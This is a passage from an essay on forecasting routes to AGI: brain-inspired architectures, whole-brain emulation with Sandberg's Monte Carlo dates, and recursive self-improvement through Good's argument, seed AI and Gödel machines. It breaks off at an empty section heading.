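Kurzweil and Allen both accepted that data about the brain would grow, but they disagreed about whether models of the brain would follow closely behind. The evidence since 2011 favours Allen on this point, because scientists did not have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Allen's conclusion is less secure than his objection, because it also requires that nobody build an equivalent from scratch. The large language models of the 2020s were built from scratch rather than from models of the brain. If a machine passes Kurzweil's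 test by 2029, he will have been right about the date, but the reason he gave in 2005 will have been mostly wrong.

### A single algorithm for the cortex

Kurzweil's claim about repetition became more specific in his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*. He told O'Keefe (2013), in the interview *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that the neocortex, which he put at 80% of the human brain, "all runs the same algorithm". In his theory, it consists of about 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons each. Each module learns to recognise one pattern, and the modules form a hierarchy in which higher ones recognise patterns in the output of lower ones. A module near the bottom might respond to the crossbar of a letter A, one above it to the whole letter, and one higher still to the word "apple". Kurzweil acknowledged that much of neuroscience assumes instead that different regions run different algorithms.

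If he is right, the software problem is much smaller, because scientists need to work out only one module and how the modules connect. But his modules would contain 30 billion neurons in total, nearly twice the 16 billion or so that anatomists have counted in the human cortex. The theory could still hold with fewer modules, but it needs evidence that one algorithm is enough for vision, language and planning.

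Jeff Hawkins, the designer of the PalmPilot pocket computer, had started from the same idea. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all parts of the neocortex perform the same basic operation, since they look alike under a microscope. Hawkins suggested in his book *On Intelligence* (2004) that this operation is prediction, and that the cortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to anticipate the next sensory input. In 2005 he co-founded Numenta to develop software on this principle, and its early programs looked for anomalies in streams of data.

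He revised the theory in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). The basic unit is now the cortical column, a small cylinder of tissue that runs through all the layers of the cortex. He estimates that a person has about 150,000 of them. Each column learns complete models of objects, not just single features, by storing what it senses together with where on the object it senses it. Somebody who touches a coffee cup in the dark with one fingertip has to move the finger around before recognising it. With five fingertips, one grasp may be enough, because the columns for the different fingers combine their possible matches and settle on the object that fits them all.

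The Thousand Brains Project, which began inside Numenta and is now an independent non-profit, is building AI on this theory. Its open-source system, Monty, is named after Mountcastle. Monty has learning modules that stand in for columns, and it learns objects by moving a sensor over them. Leadholm and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested it on simulated household objects and reported that it quickly learned to recognise them and work out their orientation, and could learn new objects without forgetting earlier ones. Conventional neural networks often do forget in this situation. Hawkins's theory implies that the mechanism Monty uses to perceive objects should also handle language and abstract thought, but this has not yet been tested with Monty.

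### Japan's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

Hiroshi Yamakawa's programme does not require a single algorithm. He chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit organisation. According to slides by Arakawa (2019), who worked there, the organisation dates from 2015 and promotes the open development of human-like AGI by studying the brain's overall architecture.

Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, argues that engineers can combine machine-learning methods in too many ways to search them all for one that produces general intelligence. Because the brain is a working example, he proposes considering only designs that resemble it.

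A hypothetical example shows how much this could narrow the search. Suppose a mind needs ten modules and engineers have ten candidate methods for each, which gives 10¹⁰ combinations. Each module may or may not send signals to each of the other nine, so there are 90 possible links and 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, ways to wire them. If anatomy settles the wiring, only the 10¹⁰ combinations of methods remain. If experiments on the brain then narrow each module to two plausible methods, 1,024 designs remain, and a team could try them all. Narrowing the search this way is useful only if the brain's wiring also suits computers.

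Some people in the initiative read the neuroscience literature and draw up a *brain reference architecture*, a description of how information flows between regions, with a hypothesis about what each region computes. Where experiments leave the function open, they look for a division of labour that would work and is consistent with the known anatomy. Others then write software for the components, using the description as a specification. No one has to understand the whole brain at once, which partly answers Allen. In Future of Life Institute's *Understanding AGI* (2017), Yamakawa says that existing neural networks already offer partial counterparts to the brain's components, so engineers can plan a route to AGI that uses them. He also expects people to find it comparatively easy to communicate with an AI that thinks as they do.

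In *The Future of AI*, an undated text from the Embassy of Japan in Bulgaria, a representative of the initiative says it aims to complete human-like AGI by 2030. The date is a target, not a probability, and the same text gives the expected arrival of AGI as "after 2030".

The initiative does not appear close to its 2030 target. Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)*, presented at a Japanese AI conference in May 2025, that their approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems". They proposed a new system for writing and testing such software. The project still needed those tools five years before its target, so most of the building lay ahead. The project is also small: in *Calling for Applications*, Yamakawa offered a certificate and 50,000 yen, a few hundred dollars, for promising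 work on brain-inspired AGI in 2025. If the approach succeeds by 2030, it will probably be because larger laboratories take it up.

### What AI has taken from brain science

Hawkins and Yamakawa both think AI needs to borrow more from the brain. It has already borrowed several ideas, although people disagree about how much those ideas contributed.

The oldest example is the artificial neuron. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple logical devices. In the version Kurzweil describes in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, each unit multiplies its inputs by the strengths of their connections, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the strengths until the network gives the right answers. Today's language models are very large networks developed from this design.

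Computer vision borrowed a more specific design from the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and found that some responded to an edge at one angle in one place, while others responded to the same edge anywhere in a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in 1980 in a program called the neocognitron, which alternated layers that detect a feature with layers that tolerate shifts in its position. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used a similar structure, the convolutional network, to read handwritten postcodes, and in the 2010s larger networks of this type greatly improved image recognition.

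In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, ideas have passed in both directions between AI and the study of animals and their brains. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed some of its main methods in the 1980s, partly from psychologists' theories of how animals learn to expect a reward. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like the error signal in those methods, so in that case an idea from AI explained something about the brain. In 2015 DeepMind described a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games. The program stored its past moves and trained on them again in random order, which DeepMind compared with the way the hippocampus appears to replay recent events. Long-Ji Lin had already introduced this technique for robots in 1992, to get more out of each experience. The comparison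 with the hippocampus may have encouraged DeepMind's researchers, but the method didn't depend on it.

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded DeepMind, and three neuroscientists used examples like these to argue that AI has drawn heavily on neuroscience. They argued that the brain can both suggest new algorithms and confirm that an existing one could be part of a general intelligence. The second benefit is hard to assess, because whether a method works doesn't depend on whether the brain does something similar.

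There is a good case that AI owes little to neuroscience. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains nearly all modern networks, works out how much each connection contributed to an error by passing the error backwards through the layers. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that real neurons do not seem to do this, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain has an equivalent. Engineers at Google designed the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, in 2017 to translate text faster on parallel processors. Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI, general methods that use more computation had beaten attempts to build in people's ideas about how minds work.

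Kurzweil's own history of the field supports this view more than he intends. He writes that researchers devised neural networks before they understood in detail how biological ones are organised, and that one advantage of the approach is that "it allows you to solve problems without understanding them". In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt showed him the Perceptron, an early neural network that Rosenblatt had built. It recognised printed letters but failed when their size or font changed, and Rosenblatt told him that the remedy was to add more layers. By Kurzweil's account, this was not practical until the mid-2010s, when computers were cheap enough and there were enough training examples. He does not say that it also required a discovery about the brain, although he believes that deep learning is now re-creating the powers of the neocortex.

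The clearest of these borrowings from neuroscience also come from old and rather coarse findings. Hubel and Wiesel used electrodes to record from one cell at a time, decades before the scanners and databases whose growth Kurzweil extrapolated. If his account of the software were right, the large amount of detailed brain data collected since 2005 should have produced several methods that leading AI systems now depend on, but it is hard to name one.

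## The case for copying a brain in software

Kurzweil's forecast depended on scientists understanding the brain, which they have done more slowly than he expected. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) argues that engineers could instead copy a brain if they knew only its parts, their connections and how each part responds to signals. The report, usually known as the roadmap, came out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what such a copy would require.

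### What a copy has to reproduce

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Suppose a system is in state *x* at time *t*, receives an input *I* and produces an output *O*:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

In the first system, the rule *f* turns each state into the next, and *g* turns the state into behaviour. A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if it also follows the same *f*, though its states may be labelled differently.

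The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between emulating a person's brain and imitating their writing with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write just like the diarist, but if someone asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

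Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that a software copy of a brain behave as the original might have done under the same noise. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so tiny differences grow, and no copy could match its original thought for thought.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* describes several degrees of success. An emulation might show the full range of human behaviour and learning ability without resembling anyone in particular. A better one would be recognisable as a specific person, with most of that person's memories and skills. The first kind is enough for a forecast of AGI, because a generic human mind that can learn new jobs already meets most definitions, though people who hope to live on as software need the second.

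*Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes the method as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". An example from the roadmap shows how this could work. Some neuroscientists think that the brain ties separate features into one concept by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. If they are right, an accurate model of the neurons and their connections would produce the rhythm even if its programmers had never heard of the theory.

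Copying a brain in software avoids much, but not all, of Allen's complexity brake. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulating a brain requires some understanding of how it functions. Engineers need theories to tell them which details of the brain to record, and enough knowledge of normal brain activity to recognize when a copy is malfunctioning.

### Scanning, translating and running

The first step is to scan the brain. Technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice, probably with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the workshop's consensus was that the scan should resolve points of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A somewhat finer map of a whole human brain would fill about a billion terabytes, at one byte per point.

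The second step, which Sandberg and Bostrom call translation, turns the images into a model. Software has to correct distortions, fill in lost data, trace every cell from slice to slice and find the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. It must then identify each type of cell and estimate how strongly each synapse acts. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model including the electrical state of every part of every neuron would take up 10,000 terabytes, a hundred-thousandth of the size of the finer map.

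In the third step, a computer runs the model, updating every part thousands of times a second. The emulation also needs a simulated body and environment, but these add little to the computing power required. A convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of what Sandberg and Bostrom thought the brain itself would probably require.

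The plan has two phases. In the first, researchers work out how much detail they need and show on small pieces of tissue that they can infer function from a scan. This phase ends with an automated process that takes in tissue and produces a working model. The second phase mostly involves scaling up, from worms or insects to mice, then larger mammals, then people. This progression allows intermediate tests that few other proposals for AGI can offer. For example, researchers could train a snail before scanning it and see whether the copy remembered its training.

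### How much detail is enough

An engineer can emulate an old computer without modelling the electrons in its circuits, because only the pattern of ones and zeros affects what the computer does next. Physicists call this scale separation, meaning that small-scale events influence the large scale only through a few summary quantities. Turbulent fluids lack it, so no one can predict their large-scale flow without modelling the small eddies. Whole-brain emulation requires the brain to have such a separation at some scale between atoms and whole regions. Sandberg and Bostrom say emulation would be infeasible without it.

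*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven levels of detail, each including everything in the coarser ones, and estimates the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at eight of them. It then extends past trends in computing to find the earliest year in which a project could afford that much power. The ordinary-computer column assumes that processing power per dollar grows tenfold about every 6.4 years, and the supercomputer column assumes every 3.7 years.

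| Level | What the model adds | Operations per second | Earliest year, ordinary computers | Earliest year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
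| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Positions of those complexes in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

Sandberg and Bostrom give these dates for a project that spends $1 million on its computer. For a project with $1 billion, the dates in the first column could be 19 years earlier and those in the second 11 years earlier.

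The supercomputer dates appear to be wrong for the stated price of $1 million. They start from 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008, but elsewhere in the roadmap Sandberg and Bostrom say a machine that fast costs about $100 million. By their formula, $1 million would buy enough supercomputing for level 5 in 2041, not 2033. A smaller error makes the level 4 dates four to six years too early. The number of connections, the operations per connection and the steps per second multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed total.

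The choice of level matters more than the dates, corrected or not. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. Even within the range most participants chose, level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4, which delays the date by 25 years at the supercomputer rate and 45 years at the slower one.

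Based on the supercomputer trend, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is enough. On the ordinary-computer trend, only a project with about $1 billion could afford the computer by then, in 2049. They also assumed that Moore's law, the long-running trend of exponentially cheaper computing, would continue unchanged. The dates cover only when the computer would be affordable, and an emulation to run on it might not exist by then.

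A more detailed model of the brain needs more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works. Scientists understand the basic mechanics of molecules well, so a molecular model would need little new theory but an enormous computer. A model built from whole brain regions would run on a modest computer, but its designers would have to know what each region computes, the problem emulation was meant to avoid. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the first emulations to include more detail than later ones, because nobody will yet know what to leave out.

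The physicist Richard Jones thinks there is no convenient level of detail at which a brain simulation could stop. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, he points out that people designed computers with a clean layer of digital logic on top of the electronics, whereas brains evolved, so there is no reason to expect such a layer in them. He considers the molecule the basic unit of information processing in living things, because single cells used molecules to sense and respond to their surroundings long before neurons existed. A true simulation would therefore have to model the molecules, which he thinks is infeasible.

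In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about a society of emulated people, answers that engineers have already emulated some of the brain's input and output systems without modeling the molecules. Jones also stresses that molecular processes are random, but Hanson replies that randomness is easy to emulate. He adds that most people who expect emulations also expect the brain scans to record a lot of chemistry.

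Hanson's examples come from the edges of the nervous system, where engineers know what the tissue does and can check that a replacement does the same. They are weaker evidence about the interior of the brain, where the plan is to copy tissue without knowing what it does. Jones's argument also has a gap, because molecules can be essential to how neurons work without each one mattering individually. A model that tracked only their concentrations might be enough. By the roadmap's estimates, such a model would need 10²⁵ operations per second, compared with 10⁴³ for one that tracked individual molecules.

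Only experiments can settle which biological details a software copy of a brain needs, for instance by modelling the same small circuit at several levels of detail and seeing where the results start to differ. Zanichelli and colleagues still call this question "central" and "unresolved", 17 years after the roadmap. Their candidates include hormones, direct electrical junctions between neurons, and glia, the brain's other main type of cell.

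### Sandberg's model of the arrival date

Six years after the roadmap, Sandberg tried to turn it into a forecast. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used the Monte Carlo method, which means repeating a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and counting how often each result comes up. He ran 100,000 imaginary futures. In each one, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is in place:

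$$T_{\text{arrival}} = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\; T_{\text{scanning}},\; T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

The hardware date is the first year the project's budget buys enough computing power. The scanning date is when somebody can scan a whole human brain in enough detail, and the neuroscience date is when that scan can be turned into a working model. Sandberg draws six quantities at random to find the three dates.

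| Quantity | How each run draws it |
|---|---|
| Level of detail needed | Centred on detailed electrophysiology (about level 5), with a spread of one level |
| Money for computing | Between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely |
| Future price of computing | An S-shaped curve, fitted to a random resampling of historical data |
| Start of large-scale research | Some time in the 30 years after 2014 |
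| Years from that start to a working scanner | Normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 10, with minus signs dropped |
| Years from that start to interpreting the scans | A broader distribution, with standard deviation 30 |

The curve for computing is S-shaped because Sandberg assumed that physical limits would eventually stop prices from falling. He based the ten years for scanning on the Human Genome Project, another effort to scale up a measurement that scientists could already make.

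In one run, with made-up draws, the brain might need level 5, or 10²² operations per second. The project has $100 million for its computer, so each dollar must buy 10¹⁴ operations per second. A dollar bought 10⁹ in 2014, and that figure rises tenfold every eight years, so the hardware is ready after five tenfold rises, in 2054. Large-scale research on the scanner and on interpretation takes 14 and 25 years respectively, both starting in 2026, so the scanner is ready in 2040 and interpretation in 2051. Emulation arrives in 2054 because hardware is the last requirement to be met.

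With $1 billion, the same project would need only four tenfold rises, and the hardware would be ready in 2046. The neuroscience would not be ready until 2051, so the tenfold larger budget would bring emulation forward by three years.

Across all the runs, Sandberg found a 50% chance of emulation before 2064, assuming it ever happens. He then repeated the runs with a different set of historical computing data, from the economist William Nordhaus.

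| | Main data | Nordhaus data |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of successful runs arrive by | 2053 | 2047 |
| Half arrive by | 2064 | 2059 |
| Three quarters arrive by | 2080 | 2074 |
| Chance of arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Hardware is the last requirement | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience is last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning is last | 8% | 17% |
| Runs in which hardware never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |

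The chance of an early date is so low largely because all three requirements must be met. If each independently had a 30% chance of being met before 2040, the chance of all three would be 2.7%. Scanning and interpretation are not independent in Sandberg's model, because they share a starting year, but the effect is similar.

The dates in the table leave out the runs that fail. With those included, about 40% of the main runs produce an emulation by 2064, and the chance of one before 2040 falls to about 2%. The median date with the Nordhaus data is five years earlier, but it excludes the just over half of runs in which computing never becomes cheap enough. Those runs have the slowest hardware, so leaving them out makes the rest look early. Counting the failed runs, the chance before 2040 is about 5% with the Nordhaus data.

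The shape of the computing curve affects the forecast more than the choice of data. When Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curve with a steady exponential, the median moved to 2115. The date is later, even though an exponential never levels off, because this one follows the average growth rate of the whole historical record. That rate was slower than the growth after 2000, so the exponential lies below the S-shaped curves for most of this century. A forecaster could get earlier dates by fitting an exponential to recent years only. Sandberg warned that forecasters can get nearly any rate of progress by choosing where the trend begins.

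He required each emulation to run at the speed of a real brain, which makes his dates too late, because an emulation running at a tenth of that speed would need only a tenth of the computing power. He also left out the cost of energy, which makes the dates too early. In most of his runs, one emulation needs much more power than a living brain uses, and in a few it needs more than the world's current electricity production. He said that the results mostly combine his own guesses and that readers should take them "with a great deal of salt".

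Sandberg's estimates are still the most explicit that anyone working on this route had made by then, and they give little support to a date in the 2030s. To expect human emulation that early, one would have to think Sandberg was too pessimistic on several points at once. For example, a fairly coarse model would have to be enough, and large-scale research would have to start almost immediately and soon solve the problem of interpretation. Bostrom was not much more optimistic. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, he judged in his book *Superintelligence* that the necessary technologies were attainable by very roughly mid-century. Nearly half of the AGI group in Müller and Bostrom's survey favoured this route, but the group's median date of 2040 is hard to justify by this route alone.

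How much warning people would get also depends on which requirement is met last. If hardware is last, researchers will probably emulate mice and other small animals years before they emulate a person, because a mouse has only about a thousandth as many synapses. If neuroscience is last, success could come suddenly after decades of apparent stagnation, and by then computers might be cheap enough to run a great many copies from the start.

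### Steady work and insight

Despite these uncertainties, emulation may be easier to forecast than other routes to AGI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) separates achievements that need only "grind", meaning money and hard work, from those that need a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video game studios usually announce release dates that are too early, but not absurdly so, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Moore's law is an extreme case, in which the efforts of thousands of engineers average out to a smooth trend.

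New ideas are much harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, even though they know exactly what they are trying to prove. AI researchers waiting for an insight usually can't say what it will be about.

Armstrong and Sotala complain that many forecasters extrapolate computing power to the level of the brain and assume that AI will follow, without showing that no new idea is needed. They consider emulation one of the few cases where forecasters have convincingly shown that none is. The goal is clear, a working example exists, and much of the work is speeding up and scaling up what laboratories can already do.

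That describes building computers well and scanning reasonably well, but it fits the translation step poorly. Two neurons might each have a synapse onto the other. If both synapses are excitatory, a signal can keep itself going between the two cells. If both are inhibitory, whichever neuron fires first silences the other. A scan that showed only the shape of the wiring would look the same in both cases. Electron microscopes reveal shape extremely well but show little of the chemistry that determines what a synapse does. Sandberg and Bostrom listed this among their main uncertainties and gave the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists had mapped its 302 neurons and their connections by 1986, but in 2008 scientists still lacked detailed measurements of how those neurons behave electrically.

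Researchers could try to fill the gap by recording from the living brain before they scan it. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings to cover only a limited part of larger brains for the foreseeable future, so researchers will have to infer much of the function from structure and chemistry. The group calls inferring function directly from structure "an unsolved challenge".

Sandberg wrote that there is probably no way to estimate progress on this problem, because nobody will know which past projects it resembles until much of the work is done. He used a broad distribution for neuroscience to reflect that uncertainty, and he assumed that a solution exists. The shares of runs limited by neuroscience, 35% and 51%, also depend on that guessed distribution.

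Emulation has to wait for the slowest of the three requirements, so a reliable forecast of computing power can rule out early dates but cannot show that emulation will arrive once computers are fast enough. Armstrong and Sotala's argument applies much better to the second phase of the roadmap than to the first. If researchers can emulate an insect with an automated process, the remaining work will be mostly a matter of money and scale, and forecasters could estimate when a human brain will be emulated with more confidence than Sandberg had in 2014.

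## The case for a system that rewrites itself

People have to do all the engineering, whether they work out the brain's design or copy a brain. A program that improved itself would take over some of that work, and perhaps eventually all of it. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, says computer scientists have dreamed of such software since their field began. Anyone who bases a forecast on such software has to explain how a program could improve itself and why the improvements would not soon run out.

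### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. His argument has four steps.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
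3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, so there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the definition, but it yields only one round of improvement. The fourth requires that, as machines improve, their ability to find the next improvement rises faster than the difficulty of finding it, a premise Good did not state. If a machine is twice as good a designer as its predecessor but the next improvement is twice as hard to find, it makes progress no faster.

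In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a version of this premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that if one machine is more intelligent than another by some proportion, the machines it can design will be more intelligent by the same proportion. In his example of how the thesis might fail, a 10% gain leads to a gain of 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%, however many generations followed.

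The premise can be written as an equation. Let *I* be a program's intelligence, *A* the amount of design work it can do in a year, and *D* the work needed to raise *I* by one unit. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{A(I)}{D(I)}$$

Good's argument holds only if *A/D* rises as the program improves. The speed of improvement depends heavily on how much it rises. The table shows how long a program would take to double its intelligence ten times if the first doubling takes a year.

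| As *I* grows, *A/D* | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion | Four times as long as the last | About 350,000 years |
| Stays the same | Twice as long as the last | 1,023 years |
| Rises in proportion | As long as the last | 10 years |
| Rises with the square of *I* | Half as long as the last | Just under 2 years |

Between the second and third rows, ability rises faster than difficulty, as the hidden premise requires, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. Growth that most people would call an explosion requires at least the conditions in the third row.

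The speed of self-improvement also depends on how soon each gain can help produce the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares the process to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, that slowly only because a few of them arrived late. With the same multiplication from immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, a program that finds a faster algorithm might use it within minutes, while one that designs a better chip has to wait for somebody to build a factory.

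Good's argument also starts rather late for a forecast of human-level AI, because an ultraintelligent machine is already far beyond human level. Self-improvement can bring the human-level date forward only if it begins earlier. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had described the earlier stages. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's potential would cost only a small percentage more than the baby. People could then educate the baby Newton machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one. In this account, people do all the work up to and including building the baby Newton machine.

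### Yudkowsky's seed AI

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argues that a seed AI, a program that modifies itself, could begin improving itself while still well below human level overall. At first, its programmers would do nearly all the important work, and the program would work on small parts of itself for which they could supply a simple measure of success. As it improved, it would take on larger parts.

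Such a program might overtake people at programming before it matched them at anything else, because computers do not get bored and carry out long sequences of simple steps far faster than neurons can. Yudkowsky also suggested giving the AI a sense for code comparable to human vision. He likened human programmers to blind painters, because they have to reason abstractly about code they cannot perceive directly.

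Speed and patience are not enough for a program to keep improving itself, as optimising compilers show. An optimising compiler translates a program into machine instructions and rearranges them to run faster. A programmer can run the compiler on its own code and get a faster compiler. But the faster compiler applies the same optimisations as before, so a second round gains nothing. Yudkowsky's "ladder question" is whether the improvements a program can find at one level make it intelligent enough to find another set. He compared the possible results to a row of dominoes, in which the first might knock over one more, a handful or the entire row.

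Yudkowsky calls the growth of human knowledge "weakly self-improving" because each discovery makes others easier but human brains stay much the same. A seed AI would be "strongly" self-improving because its discoveries would improve the mind that made them. He concludes that its progress need not follow the exponential curve of human culture and could be slower at first and faster later.

Seed AI would still be hard to build. Yudkowsky insisted that self-improvement would bring large benefits only once a program already had some general intelligence, and he called building such a program "a heroic feat in itself". Most of his chapter is about how to do that, but he later wrote on his website that he no longer considered its theory useful for building an AI. The argument about the ladder doesn't depend on that theory, but it doesn't explain how to build the initial program, which is the hardest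 part of the work.

### How a Gödel machine works

Yudkowsky's account lacked an exact rule for when a program should change itself, and Schmidhuber supplied one. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

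1. The machine runs an ordinary problem solver, which acts on its surroundings and collects rewards. The solver can be quite poor to begin with.
2. The machine's memory also holds a set of axioms, statements in formal logic that it takes as true. They describe how the hardware works, what the machine's starting program is, what its designers know about its surroundings and what each computation costs.
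3. Another axiom states the goal. Usually this is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

4. While the solver works, a search program generates possible rewrites and looks for a proof that one of them satisfies

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

5. When it finds such a proof, and there is still time to act on it, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace the solver, the search program or both.

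A program can contain a full description of itself, and programmers have long known how to write one that prints its own text. The search tries out short programs that write proofs, rather than going through every possible proof in order of length, because a short program can sometimes produce a very long proof.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem concerns the comparison in step 4 between switching now and continuing to search. Continuing to search includes every rewrite the search might find later, so a proof that switching now is better must cover those rewrites too. The machine therefore never accepts a small improvement that would prevent a larger one. The theorem assumes that the axioms do not contradict one another.

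The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will find a useful rewrite soon, or at all. Any rewrite it does find is optimal only relative to the machine's goal, axioms and starting search, any of which could be badly chosen. If the axioms leave out something important about the world, an optimal rewrite might still turn out badly.

### A machine that presses a lever

A simple example shows how the comparison works. A machine runs for 1,000 steps and earns a point whenever it presses a lever. Its solver checks a light and then presses, which takes two steps. The solver and the search for proofs take alternate steps, so the machine presses the lever once every four steps. According to its axioms, the light never affects the reward, and installing any rewrite takes 20 steps, during which the machine can do nothing else.

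At step 200 the search finds rewrite A, which ignores the light and so presses the lever twice as often. If the machine could never change again, A would earn 390 points over the remaining 800 steps, compared with 200 if it made no change. But suppose the search needs only another 40 steps to find rewrite B, which drops both the light and the search and presses the lever at every step.

| Choice at step 200 | Finds B at step | Points before installing B | Points after | Total |
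|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install A first | 260 | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Keep searching | 240 | 10 | 740 | 750 |

Installing A would delay B by 20 steps, and that delay would lose more than A's extra presses would gain. The claim that A beats further searching is false, so the machine cannot prove it as long as its axioms are true. Without having to predict B, the machine finds no proof in favour of A and keeps searching.

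A proof in favour of B is short. No program can press the lever more than once per step, and a later rewrite would also take 20 steps to install, so waiting can only lose points. The machine switches to B at step 240 and never looks for another improvement. Schmidhuber accepts such outcomes. In *2006* (2007), a later survey of AI, he notes that a rewrite can be optimal even if it destroys the search for proofs.

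If the axioms were wrong and a red light meant that pressing the lever would damage the machine, the proof would still be valid, and the machine would install B and damage itself.

### Whether useful rewrites can be proved

A few axioms completely describe the lever machine's world. In more interesting settings, a machine may be unable to prove that a good rewrite is good. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. According to Rice's theorem, no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and that in some specially constructed environments it could never prove one.

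He replies that Rice's theorem concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime. The machine also does not have to calculate exactly how much reward a rewrite will bring. For instance, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its search is worth a brief interruption.

*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, another of Schmidhuber's papers, adds that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans will not find one either. This is much less convincing, because people seldom prove that an improvement will work before they adopt it. The transformer's designers tested it on translation and saw that it did well. Schmidhuber's own earlier programs similarly changed themselves, measured whether rewards had since come faster, and undid the changes that had not helped. He considers this method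 theoretically much weaker than proof, but more recent self-rewriting programs, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, also rely on experiments.

A subtler difficulty arises when the rewritten machine will itself act on proofs. Before switching, the present machine has to prove that its successor's later decisions will be good, which seems to require proving that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result related to Gödel's, implies that a consistent system cannot prove this in general about proofs from its own axioms. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013. Each version could accept only successors with weaker axioms, but then the machine's reasoning would grow weaker with each rewrite. Schmidhuber's theorem still holds, because it covers only rewrites that the machine has proved useful, but the most valuable rewrites may be among those it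 cannot prove useful.

### How long the search would take

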